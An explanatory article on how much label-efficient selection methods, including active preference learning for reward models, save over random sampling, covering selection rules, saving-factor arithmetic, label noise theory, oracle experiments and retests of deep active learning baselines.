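# How much do label-efficient alignment methods save over random sampling?

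## What does it mean to save labels over random sampling?

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next to train a machine-learning model. The usual alternative is random sampling, which draws examples uniformly from the same collection. Labelling takes time and money, sometimes a lot of both. For example, a trained linguist can take nearly seven hours to mark up the individual sounds in one minute of speech (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). If a thousand well-chosen labels train a model as well as two thousand random ones, active learning has halved the cost of labelling.

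The idea has spread to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because much of that work depends on human judgement. People read two answers from a chatbot and say which is better, and training then pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer they prefer. Methods that choose which answers to show people are meant to reduce the number of judgements needed. Any estimate of that reduction depends on a comparison with random sampling and on how researchers choose to measure the difference.

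### The pool-based loop

Most active learning starts from a pool, a large set of unlabelled examples such as an archive of photographs or a file of chatbot prompts. The procedure then runs in a loop, which Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, set out in its standard form:

1. Draw a small seed set at random from the pool, collect labels for it, and train a model on them.
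2. Run the model over the rest of the pool and score every example with a formula, the selection rule (the literature also says "acquisition function" or "query strategy").
3. Send the batch with the best scores to the annotators.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the model, and go back to step 2 until the label budget runs out.

In their image experiments, Werner and colleagues added 500 labels per round and stopped at 10,000 to 30,000, so a single run meant training the model 20 to 60 times. Requesting one label at a time would keep the scores as current as possible, but the model would have to be retrained after every label, so projects work in batches. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, found that wildlife projects commonly use batches of 20 to 100, and they cite work in other fields with batches of up to a million images.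 Batches can contain many near-duplicates. If one blurry photograph of a deer scores highly, so do the nine frames the camera took just after it, and the annotators end up labelling the same deer ten times.

In most published experiments, researchers start with a labeled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the selection rule picks that example. Nobody has to label anything during the experiment, which makes it easy to repeat, but the setup treats every label as if it took the same effort to give.

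### How selection rules score an example

Uncertainty rules pick the examples on which the current model is least sure. A common score is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities p(y) over the possible labels y:

score(x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The score is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With only two possible labels, the rule picks the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Settles demonstrates the benefit on 400 artificial points in two overlapping clouds. A simple classifier trained on 30 random points labels 70% of the rest correctly. The same classifier trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty gets 90%, because the chosen points are concentrated near the border between the clouds. But the rule can also pick an outlier that lies on the border, and its label teaches the model little about the other examples.

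Diversity rules ignore the model's predictions and look for examples unlike those already labelled. One version, which *k-Volume* (2026) writes out, scores an example by its distance d to the nearest labelled one:

score(x) = min d(x, x′), over all labelled examples x′

The distance is usually measured between embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs. These rules don't need reliable predictions, so they suit the cold start, the early phase when the model has seen too few labels for its uncertainty to guide selection well. But they can use labels on inputs the model already handles well.

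Committee rules train several models on the same labels and pick the examples on which the models disagree. With C models, one score is the average distance between each member's prediction and the committee's mean prediction:

score(x) = (1/C) Σ KL(member's prediction ‖ mean prediction)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in practice. Training the extra models helps separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single model's prediction doesn't distinguish. A model may predict 50% because it has seen too little data (model uncertainty) or because annotators are evenly split (label noise), and more labels would fix only the first. If every model in the committee has settled on 50%, this score is zero,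 and the rule instead picks examples where another label could still change the models' predictions.

Many working systems mix the families, for instance by selecting uncertain examples and then removing near-duplicates. In the wildlife studies that McEwen and colleagues reviewed, such mixtures produced the largest gains, while the rules that did no better than random sampling tended to rely on a single criterion.

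### Preference labels and what they train

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person thinks is better. The pool here holds pairs of responses that nobody has judged yet, or prompts from which a model can generate such pairs, and the selection rule determines which pairs people should read. Each label carries at most one bit of information, though it may take a person several minutes of reading to produce.

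The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives two responses with equal scores a 50% chance each of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three has a 95% chance, so some disagreement is built in. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 labels from this formula, using a large reward model's scores in place of human opinions, and 33.6% of the labels favored the lower-scoring response. This complicates uncertainty sampling, which picks pairs with a predicted probability near 50%, because people are also most likely to disagree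 on those pairs.

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one, which is to replace the network's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole network to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the choices people made. Researchers commonly judge the model by its accuracy, the share of new preference labels it predicts correctly.

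Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train a second model, the one that will talk to users. That model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the new model π close to the model π₀ from which training began:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human opinion. If training optimizes the reward model's score too hard, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers often evaluate the finished model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a reference model's.

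Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The best solution to the RLHF problem, π, multiplies the starting model's probability for each response, π₀, by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the language model itself, so ordinary training can fit it directly. DPO removes a stage of training, but it still needs the preference labels.

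### Two gaps between two curves

A learning curve plots a model's performance on unseen examples against the number of labels in its training set. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it as an average over many training sets of each size, because any single set may be unusually good or bad by chance. To test a selection rule, researchers draw one curve for the rule and another for random sampling, with the same model and test data.

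One can then measure the gap between the curves vertically or horizontally. The vertical gap is the difference in quality at the same number of labels. Settles gives an example in which a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, accuracy was 0.810 with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random sampling, a vertical gap of eight percentage points. The horizontal gap is the difference in the number of labels needed to reach the same quality. In this example, it would be the number of extra labels that random sampling needed to reach 0.810, which can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

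The saving factor expresses the horizontal gap as a ratio:

saving factor = labels random sampling needs to reach a given quality / labels the method needs

A factor of 1 means no saving, "33% fewer labels" is a factor of 1.5, and "90% fewer" is a factor of 10. The factor relates directly to labelling cost, but it leaves out the quality level at which it was measured, and it can be 3 at one level and 1 at another. It breaks down if the two curves level off at different heights, since one method may then never reach the other's quality, however many labels it uses. A common but misleading alternative is to report the reduction relative to labelling the entire pool. McEwen and colleagues point out that a pool of several million near-identical camera-trap photographs can yield a "reduction" above 99% in which the selection rule played little part. A small random sample might have done as well.

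The area under the learning curve summarises the vertical gap instead. Werner and colleagues compute it as the plain average of test accuracy over all rounds:

area = (accuracy after round 1 + … + accuracy after the last round) / number of rounds

Averaging over rounds avoids reporting only the most flattering one. But a method that scores 60%, 70% and 80% in successive rounds has the same area under its curve as one that scores 70% throughout, even though the first is better for a project that can complete all three rounds. Viering and Loog object that the measure makes "the curious assumption that all sample sizes are equally likely". It also doesn't show how many labels a method saves.

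### The same gain as a small or a large saving

A little algebra shows how far the two gaps can drift apart. Suppose that a model trained on n random labels makes errors in proportion to n^(−b), where b says how steeply the curve falls. Suppose too that a selection rule cuts the error by 5% at every n. With m labels, the rule's error is then 0.95 × m^(−b). Setting this equal to random sampling's n^(−b) and solving for the ratio gives

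saving factor = n/m = 0.95^(−1/b)

When b = 0.5, the saving factor is 1.11, and when b = 0.1, it is 1.67. The selection rule reduces the error equally in both cases.

Viering and Loog conclude that no curve shape is universal, but many real curves come close to power laws, with exponents that vary. Standard statistical theory gives b = 0.5 (Novikov, 2026, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*). For language models learning to predict raw text, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites two estimates from the Chinchilla experiments, 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in a later re-fit. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent from patterns in the text, and its values for a collection of simple children's stories imply about 0.18.

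| b | Where the value comes from | Saving factor for a 5% cut in error | Fewer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Standard statistical theory | 1.11 | 10% |
| 0.37 | Chinchilla, later re-fit | 1.15 | 13% |
| 0.28 | Chinchilla, original analysis | 1.20 | 17% |
| 0.18 | Simple children's stories | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.1 | Illustration of a very flat curve | 1.67 | 40% |

So when the curve is flat, researchers can truthfully report the same modest gain as either a 5% improvement or a 40% reduction in labels.

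Preference data seems to produce very flat curves. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model as simulated annotator, and measured how much each one improved a language model's responses. The improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On a curve exactly proportional to that quantity, a method that adds 5% to the improvement has a saving factor of about 2.6 at 10,000 comparisons and about 3.6 at 300,000. (Their fitted curves also include a constant, so these figures are only a guide.) *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an older fit with human labels, in which a reward model's accuracy rises by 0.015 for each unit of the logarithm of dataset size. Gaining one percentage point of accuracy then takes nearly twice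 as much data if the logarithm is natural, or 4.6 times as much if it is base ten. In either case, a run that scored one point higher by chance would look like a large saving in human labour.

Label noise can exaggerate the effect further, because it sets a minimum error. Suppose random sampling gives an error of 0.25 + n^(−0.5) with n labels, where the 0.25 comes from disagreement that no model can predict. Lowering the error by 0.002 then corresponds to a saving factor of 1.09 at 400 labels and 1.56 at 10,000.

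### Why random sampling is a serious baseline

Random sampling is useful because a random sample resembles the population it came from. If one prompt in fifty asks for medical advice, a random thousand will contain about twenty such prompts, and the model will train on roughly the mixture of prompts it later receives in use. A selection rule might pick two hundred medical prompts, or none. The resemblance also lets people use a random sample to measure how often the model errs. McEwen and colleagues warn that labels chosen for uncertainty make a model look worse than it is, because they over-represent hard cases. A project that selects actively therefore needs a separate random set to check its model, and savings figures often leave out those extra labels.

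Random sampling also requires no scoring or retraining, so annotators can start on the whole batch immediately. Random batches rarely contain many near-duplicates unless the pool does. Settles notes that a random batch generally beats the most obvious alternative, which is to take the highest-scoring examples.

Finally, random sampling doesn't use a model, so a bad model can't skew the sample. An actively chosen dataset reflects the model that chose it, and Settles cautions that it may be less useful for whatever model replaces that one. This is a practical worry because AI models change often, and a set of human judgements can easily stay in use longer than the model that selected it.

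Settles nevertheless found that most published experiments favoured active learning over random sampling, though publication bias might partly explain this. Settles also cited work in which active learning needed more labels than random sampling for the same type of model. Seventeen years later, McEwen and colleagues reviewed 164 wildlife-monitoring studies. Among those that reported a random baseline, active learning reduced labelling effort by an average of 64%, a figure based on only seven studies.

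## How large can the saving be when human labels are noisy?

Active learning saves the most when labels contain no mistakes. Suppose a project has 1,000 chatbot answers sorted by length, and an annotator will call every answer above some cut-off too long. The annotator first labels the answer in the middle of the list. If it is too long, the cut-off lies in the shorter half, and otherwise in the longer half. Repeating this halves the remaining possibilities with each label, so about 10 labels are enough to locate the cut-off's exact place in the list, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

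A hundred random labels leave a gap of about 20 unlabelled answers around the cut-off, and closing that gap completely means labelling nearly all 1,000. Binary search therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 100, and the factor rises with the precision required. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives the general rule that binary search needs log(1/ε) labels and random sampling needs 1/ε, where ε is the share of items the finished classifier may get wrong.

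Even perfect labels don't guarantee such a gain. If exactly one of the 1,000 answers is bad, and it is equally likely to be any of them, finding it takes about 500 labels on average, whatever order the annotator reads them in.

### What a wrong label does to the search

If the annotator misjudges the middle answer, binary search discards the half that contains the cut-off and never returns to it. One remedy is to ask several people about each answer, but the number needed depends on how evenly opinion is split. If 60% of annotators would call an answer too long, about 100 judgements give a 95% confidence interval that excludes an even split, but if 51% would, about 10,000 are needed. Binary search converges on the cut-off, where opinion is usually most divided, so it tends to select the answers that need the most repeat judgements.

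Price and Zhou's algorithm tolerates wrong labels by keeping a weight on every candidate classifier. When a label contradicts a candidate, the algorithm cuts that candidate's weight by 18% instead of ruling it out. It also spreads its queries over many uncertain items, so that a few bad labels in one place can't lead it to the wrong classifier.

If every label has the same 10% chance of being wrong, collecting a modest number of repeat labels for each item is enough to identify the right answer, and most of the exponential saving remains. The exponential saving can be lost when some items have labels that are close to a coin toss. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) proves that it returns if the learner may decline to classify those items. That could suit preference data, since a project may not care which of two nearly equal answers wins. But a standard reward model cannot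 abstain, and the usual accuracy test includes near-ties.

### The 1/ν estimate

Theorists describe the general noisy case with two numbers. The best achievable error, ν, is the error rate of the best classifier the learner could possibly choose, measured against the labels people actually give. The excess error, ε, is how much worse than that the trained classifier may be. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) sets out the standard bounds, which leave out constant factors (and, for active learning, some logarithms):

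random sampling: at least d × ν/ε²

active learning: at most θ × (d × log(1/ε) + d × ν²/ε²)

Here d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and θ is the disagreement coefficient, explained below. The logarithmic term is left over from binary search. When ε is much smaller than ν, the other term is much larger than the logarithmic term, and the ratio between the two bounds is about 1/(θν).

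Two classifiers that each get 1% of labels wrong can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, so labels on the other 98% don't help to choose between them. Active learning skips those inputs. If each gets 30% wrong, they may disagree on as much as 60% of inputs, which leaves far fewer to skip.

With ν = 0.01, the ratio is 100. With ν = 0.3, it is 3.3.

The disagreement coefficient adjusts for how the disagreements are spread out. Take all the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs. Find the share of inputs on which any two of them disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes for any r above ε, or, in the notation of *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026):

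θ = sup over r > ε of Pr(disagreement region at radius r) / r

For the length cut-off, moving the border by r in either direction puts a share 2r of the answers in dispute, so θ is 2. For the single bad answer, each candidate classifier flags a different answer, so any other candidate differs from the best one on two answers, a share of 0.002. Together, the candidates put all 1,000 answers in dispute, so θ can be as high as 1/0.002 = 500, which is large enough to cancel any saving the formula would otherwise predict.

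A large θ can also understate the possible saving. Price and Zhou construct a pool in which the candidate classifiers disagree about every item, but a small group of items is far more informative than the rest. With 1,000 candidates, 10 well-chosen labels identify the right one, while algorithms that select items only by disagreement begin by sampling almost uniformly. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) has since removed θ from the leading term of the bound. For every family of classifiers, some active algorithm beats random sampling in that term by a factor proportional to 1/ν.

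"Always better" describes the best possible algorithm as ε becomes very small, not whichever selection rule a project happens to run. At a noise rate of 30%, 1/ν is about 3.3, and the constants missing from the bounds could easily be larger than that. So 1/ν is only a rough guide, though it is enough to show that a project shouldn't expect savings as large as binary search's. In the cut-off problem, one early algorithm kept its logarithmic label count only while the permitted excess error was more than 16 times the noise rate. At 30% noise, that would be more than 480%, which is impossible.

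### Uncertainty sampling on 21 datasets

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, checked whether real data follow this pattern. They started with all 7,968 datasets on the public repository OpenML and removed those that were too small, synthetic, duplicated or otherwise unsuitable, which left 21 two-way classification problems. They trained a logistic regression on each, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Random sampling and uncertainty sampling each began with labels for 100 randomly chosen examples and continued to 1,000 labels.

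The saving factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the final error. Whenever the final error was below 10%, the factor was at least 3, and sometimes much higher.

Their theory explains why. The information a label gives about the classifier's weights (its Fisher information) is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Uncertainty sampling picks labels near p = 0.5, where this product reaches its maximum of 1/4. Random sampling gets the average over the pool, which is tiny if the model is already sure about nearly everything. When the model's probabilities are accurate on average, the pool average lies between half the final error and the final error itself, so

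1/(4 × error) < saving factor < 1/(2 × error)

A final error of 1% gives a range of 25 to 50, and an error of 30% gives at most 1.7. The lower formula drops below 1 at high error, but p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, so selection doesn't do worse than random sampling under the theory's assumptions. These include a very large number of labels, an even larger pool, and data arranged symmetrically around the border between the classes.

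At practical labelling budgets, the saving can fall well short of what the formula predicts. Mussmann and Liang also tested two artificial datasets, each made of two overlapping clouds of points. In one, the clouds overlapped so much that even the best classifier would get 21% of the points wrong, and the saving factor never reached 1.1, although the formula predicts at least 1.2. In the other, the best classifier would get only 1% wrong, and the factor was about 5 after 200 chosen labels and still rising towards the predicted 23 or more.

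The saving also seems to shrink as error rises in neural networks. Mussmann and Liang cite image experiments by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which the saving factor was 6 on handwritten digits (1% error), 2 on photographs in 10 classes (10% error) and 1 on photographs in 100 classes (35% error). Mussmann and Liang advise sampling at random until the test error falls below about 10%, and only then switching to uncertainty sampling.

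### How often people agree about preferences

The error rate in preference data is well above 10%. In the 2022 paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who labelled their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group of annotators about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

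The rate at which annotators agree limits the lowest achievable error but doesn't determine it. Suppose two annotators judge each pair independently and agree 73% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, each annotator picks the more popular response 84% of the time, and a perfect predictor would be wrong about 16% of their labels. If instead everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 54%, a perfect predictor would be wrong about 27% of the labels. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives an error between these two figures.

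| Final error | Where it might arise | 1/ν | Mussmann and Liang's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Handwritten digits | 100 | 25 to 50 |
| 10% | Photographs in 10 classes | 10 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 16% | 73% agreement, all pairs equally hard | 6 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| 27% | 73% agreement, pairs either unanimous or coin tosses | 3.7 | 1 to 1.9 |
| 34% | Aouad and colleagues' simulated preferences | 3 | 1 to 1.5 |

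The relation therefore suggests a saving factor between 1 and 3 for preference labels. A real reward model is never a perfect predictor, so its saving should be towards the lower end of that range. A tenfold saving would require a final error of 5% or less.

Extending the formula this far is fairly reasonable. If a project freezes a language model and trains only the last layer of the reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses. This no longer holds if the project trains the whole network, because the features then change with the labels. The estimate also assumes that the pool resembles the test data and that the goal is average accuracy. Selection helps more if a project needs good behaviour on every prompt, including rare ones.

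### Where theory favours choosing the comparisons

Nirjhar Das and colleagues made that case in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2025). They measured a trained policy by the largest gap, on any prompt, between the reward of the best available response and the reward of the response the policy picks. They proved that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave this gap roughly constant, because the sample may miss the few prompts that would supply the information the model lacks. Their rule picks the comparison whose outcome the current model estimates least precisely. With T labels, the resulting policy's gap shrinks in proportion to d/√T, where d is now the number of features that describe a pair of responses.

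The result depends heavily on using the worst-case gap as the measure, so the theorem doesn't imply that random sampling does badly on the averages that most experiments report. A model that fails on one rare prompt in ten thousand has a large worst-case gap but a nearly perfect average. If that prompt is about a drug overdose, the worst case may well be the right measure.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that Das and colleagues' rule also wastes labels. A wide confidence interval doesn't matter if the whole interval is on one side of zero, since the model already knows which response is better. Their rule instead scores each pair by how far its interval would have to shrink before it no longer included zero:

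score = width of the confidence interval on either side − |estimated difference in reward|

They illustrate the difference with d pairs in which a label on one pair gives no information about the others. The better response leads by one point of reward in every pair except one, where it leads by only ε. Das and colleagues' rule cycles through the pairs almost evenly and needs about d/ε² labels to get every pair right. Zhao and Jun's rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the second needs 200, a fiftyfold saving over something close to random sampling.

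Almost all of the saving comes from requiring the last pair to be ranked correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time when its lead is 0.1. A project that accepted an error on that pair would lose 0.1 points of reward on 1% of its pairs, and it could rank the other 99 correctly with a number of random labels roughly proportional to d.

Zhao and Jun's main guarantee assumes that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and that no two responses are exactly tied. It also assumes that the algorithm can get a fresh label for the same pair as many times as it needs. The leading term of the label count is within a constant factor of the best possible, but that factor grows with the largest difference in reward. It is about 3 if the largest difference is 3 points and about 19 if it is 5. The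 algorithm also collects a second label for every comparison it selected in its main phase, because the proof requires data that earlier answers didn't influence. The simpler greedy rule above doesn't need these extra labels, but it lacks the same general guarantee.

In one of their simulations, uncertainty sampling confidently determined the direction of fewer preferences than random sampling did, with up to 20,000 labels. Of the 100 artificial pairs, 40 were near-ties that differed from one another along a single shared direction. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on those 40 and learned little about the rest.

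### How much an oracle gains

Another way to estimate the available saving is to use an oracle, a strategy that sees the hidden labels before choosing which examples to have labelled. Its results suggest how much selection could improve on random sampling. Trying every possible selection is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples from 1,000, so earlier oracles were small in scale. One by Zhou and colleagues in 2021 used a randomised search with a recommended 30,000 steps, and another by Sandrock and colleagues in 2023 looked several choices ahead, mainly on tabular data.

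In *BoSS*, Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026) built an oracle that works at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each round, ten selection strategies, including random sampling, propose ten batches each. The oracle retrains the network's last layer on each of the 100 batches and keeps the batch that most improves accuracy on the test images. The researchers ran it for 20 rounds on ten image datasets. The table shows average accuracy over early and late rounds on three of these datasets, with the best practical method picked in hindsight.

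| Dataset | Rounds | Random | Best practical method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1–7 | 71.3% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 14–20 | 91.9% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Food101 (101 classes) | 1–7 | 53.8% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Food101 (101 classes) | 14–20 | 77.0% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1–7 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 56.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 14–20 | 69.6% | 71.1% | 72.4% |

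In the late rounds on ImageNet, even a strategy that is given the answers beats random sampling by less than three percentage points, and the best practical method achieves about half that gain.

Huseljic and colleagues report accuracy, not labels saved, but their averages allow a rough conversion. On all ten datasets, the oracle's average accuracy over rounds 7 to 14 is higher than random sampling's over rounds 14 to 20. The later rounds use about 1.6 times as many labels, so the oracle's saving factor is at least about 1.6. The best practical method also beats random sampling in this comparison on only four datasets, the ones where random sampling makes the fewest errors in the late rounds (3% to 11%, compared with 23% to 30% on the other six). Mussmann and Liang also found larger savings where error was lower, although learning curves flatten as accuracy approaches 100%, which by itself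 raises the saving factor.

The oracle's accuracy isn't a strict upper limit, because the oracle considers only 100 batches per round and a better selection may exist. The oracle also chooses batches using the same test images that later measure its accuracy, which inflates the result. No real project could select batches this way. Huseljic and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how much of the gap a practical method could close.

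They also ran a more realistic version that replaced the true labels with predictions from a model trained on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10, the oracle did about as well as before. On a dataset of textures, where the network's features were a poor fit, it did worse, which they attributed to ambiguous regions where the predicted labels were often wrong.

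## Do the gains survive a well-trained random baseline?

A selection rule looks better when the random-sampling baseline is poorly trained. Much of the early work on active learning with neural networks had this flaw. In 2019 and 2020, two groups retested the leading methods on photographs using better-trained networks, and most of the advantage over random sampling disappeared. A more careful retest in 2025 found that a small part of the advantage remains.

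Much of the difference comes from regularization, techniques that make a network less likely to memorise its training examples. A network with a million or more adjustable weights can memorise 5,000 labelled photographs and still do badly on new ones. Data augmentation, one of these techniques, trains the network on altered copies of each photograph (flipped, cropped or recoloured, for instance) that keep the original label. It needs no extra work from annotators, so a project that pays for labels has good reason to use it.

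### The gains that vanished

Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, noticed that several recent papers had used no augmentation, or only simple flips. They reran four selection rules on CIFAR-10, starting from 5,000 random labels and adding 2,500 per round up to 20,000. The first picked the images with the highest entropy, the second used a committee of five networks, and the third, core-set, chose a diverse set of images. The fourth, learning loss, attached a small module to the network to predict its error on each image, and picked the images with the largest predicted error.

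Without augmentation, all four rules beat random sampling, and learning loss beat it by 3.2%. With up-to-date augmentation, every method became much more accurate, and the rules finished within 0.4% of one another, barely ahead of random sampling. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, learning loss led by 1.4% without augmentation. With augmentation, the ranking changed and some rules did worse than random sampling.

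Part of learning loss's lead came from its extra module, which acts as a regularizer, rather than from selection. Its network was already more accurate in the first round, before the method had selected any examples. A fair baseline would train a network with the same module on randomly sampled examples.

Mittal and colleagues also tried semi-supervised learning, which uses the unlabelled images already in an active learning project's pool and trains the network to give the same answer for differently altered copies of an image. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it almost matched the accuracy that the active methods reached with 20,000. Adding learning loss gained another 0.7% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the combination tended to fall behind random sampling. These figures average only two or three runs, so the 0.7% could be luck.

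The result was the same in a second task, where labeling takes more work. Annotators would have to click around the outline of every object in an image, which takes about 33 clicks. Entropy sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 points on a measure of overlap with the true outlines. Semi-supervised training then raised the random baseline by 4.1 points, and no selection rule beat that baseline.

In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) found two papers whose random baselines on CIFAR-10 differed by 13 percentage points under identical settings. Munjal's group saw far smaller gains from every selection rule in its own tests. McEwen and colleagues (2026) cite this 13-point spread as a reason not to trust a baseline from a single run.

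The table shows the accuracy of random sampling alone, as reported in two earlier papers and as measured by Munjal and colleagues. The VAAL method trains a separate network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones, then picks the unlabelled images that look least like the labelled set.

| Random sampling on CIFAR-10 | 5,000 labels | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the core-set paper | 60% | 68% | 71% | 74% |
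| Baseline in the VAAL paper | 61.4% | 68.2% | 72.3% | 76.0% |
| Munjal and colleagues, ordinary training | 69.5% | 77.3% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| Munjal and colleagues, with regularization | 79.9% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 89.7% |

With regularization, 5,000 random labels gave higher accuracy than either earlier paper had reported for 20,000, so better training alone cut the number of labels needed by a factor of more than four. The regularization combined stronger augmentation with weight averaging, which uses the average of several snapshots of the network taken during training. The earlier baselines weren't always weak, though. On CIFAR-100, Munjal and colleagues' ordinary network got 27% with 5,000 labels, slightly below the 29% in both earlier papers, and it reached 37% only with regularization. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) repeated the comparison across studies,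 and its random baselines for ordinary supervised training again beat all the other studies'.

The two curves that Munjal and colleagues measured also give a rough idea of what Mittal and colleagues' leads were worth in labels. Near 20,000 labels, a lead of 3.2 points on the ordinary curve corresponds to a saving factor of at least 1.3. A lead of 0.4 points on the regularized curve corresponds to about 1.07. (The two groups used different networks, so these are only approximate.)

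Munjal and colleagues tested whether any method beat random sampling by drawing five starting sets of labels and training five networks on each, for 25 runs per method. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 1 to 2.5 points. Random sampling sometimes had the highest average. On CIFAR-10 with 15,000 labels, it scored 80.36% and the runner-up scored 80.25%. None of the seven active methods differed significantly from random sampling.

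A small gain could still have gone undetected, because the results varied so much that even 25 runs could miss a true lead of about one point. On their ordinary curve at 15,000 labels, gaining one point takes about 2,100 extra labels, so a lead of that size would be a saving factor of 1.14. The experiment is good evidence against large savings.

### How better training can erase a gain

To separate the effect of the chosen images from the effect of training, Munjal and colleagues saved the CIFAR-10 images that each rule had selected using one network, then trained a second network on them in several ways. With Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, VAAL's images beat random ones by 1.6 points at 10,000 labels and 2.3 points at 15,000. With stochastic gradient descent, an older algorithm, they did slightly worse than random images. The change of algorithm had raised the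 random baseline at 10,000 labels from 74.1% to 80.1%. When they added regularization to stochastic gradient descent, none of the rules they tried beat random sampling by more than 0.3 points.

One likely reason is that selection and augmentation can teach a network the same thing. Suppose every labelled deer faces left. The network's predictions for right-facing deer are uncertain, so an uncertainty rule selects those photographs for labelling. Flipping the labelled photographs gives the network right-facing examples without any new labels, and the rule loses its advantage.

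Selection may also act as a regularizer in its own right, through its bias towards hard examples. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how to remove this bias by giving each chosen example a weight in training:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the probability that the rule would pick this example as its m-th choice. Under random sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the pool is very large and the rule was five times as likely as random sampling to pick an example, that example gets a weight of about 0.2.

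The correction improved simple models such as linear regression, but it either made no difference to neural networks or made them worse. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the bias helps neural networks because it offsets overfitting. Overfitting makes the training error too low, and a surplus of hard examples raises it. If so, a well-regularized network would benefit less from the bias.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using a type of network that overfits very little. Removing the bias should have helped such a network, but it didn't. They propose a different explanation, based on how error splits into systematic and random parts, so it is unclear how much of the early gains came from this effect.

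Better training can also make selection work better, because a more accurate network estimates its own uncertainty better. In *Effective Evaluation of Deep Active Learning on Image Classification Tasks*, Beck, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation improved both the accuracy and the label efficiency of Badge, a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity. Munjal and colleagues' own results on ImageNet also support this. Without regularization, VAAL led random sampling by 0.4 points with 15% of the dataset labelled and by almost nothing with 25%. With regularization, the leads were 1.3 and 0.4 points. They could run each setting only once, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit the idea that regularization always removes the gain.

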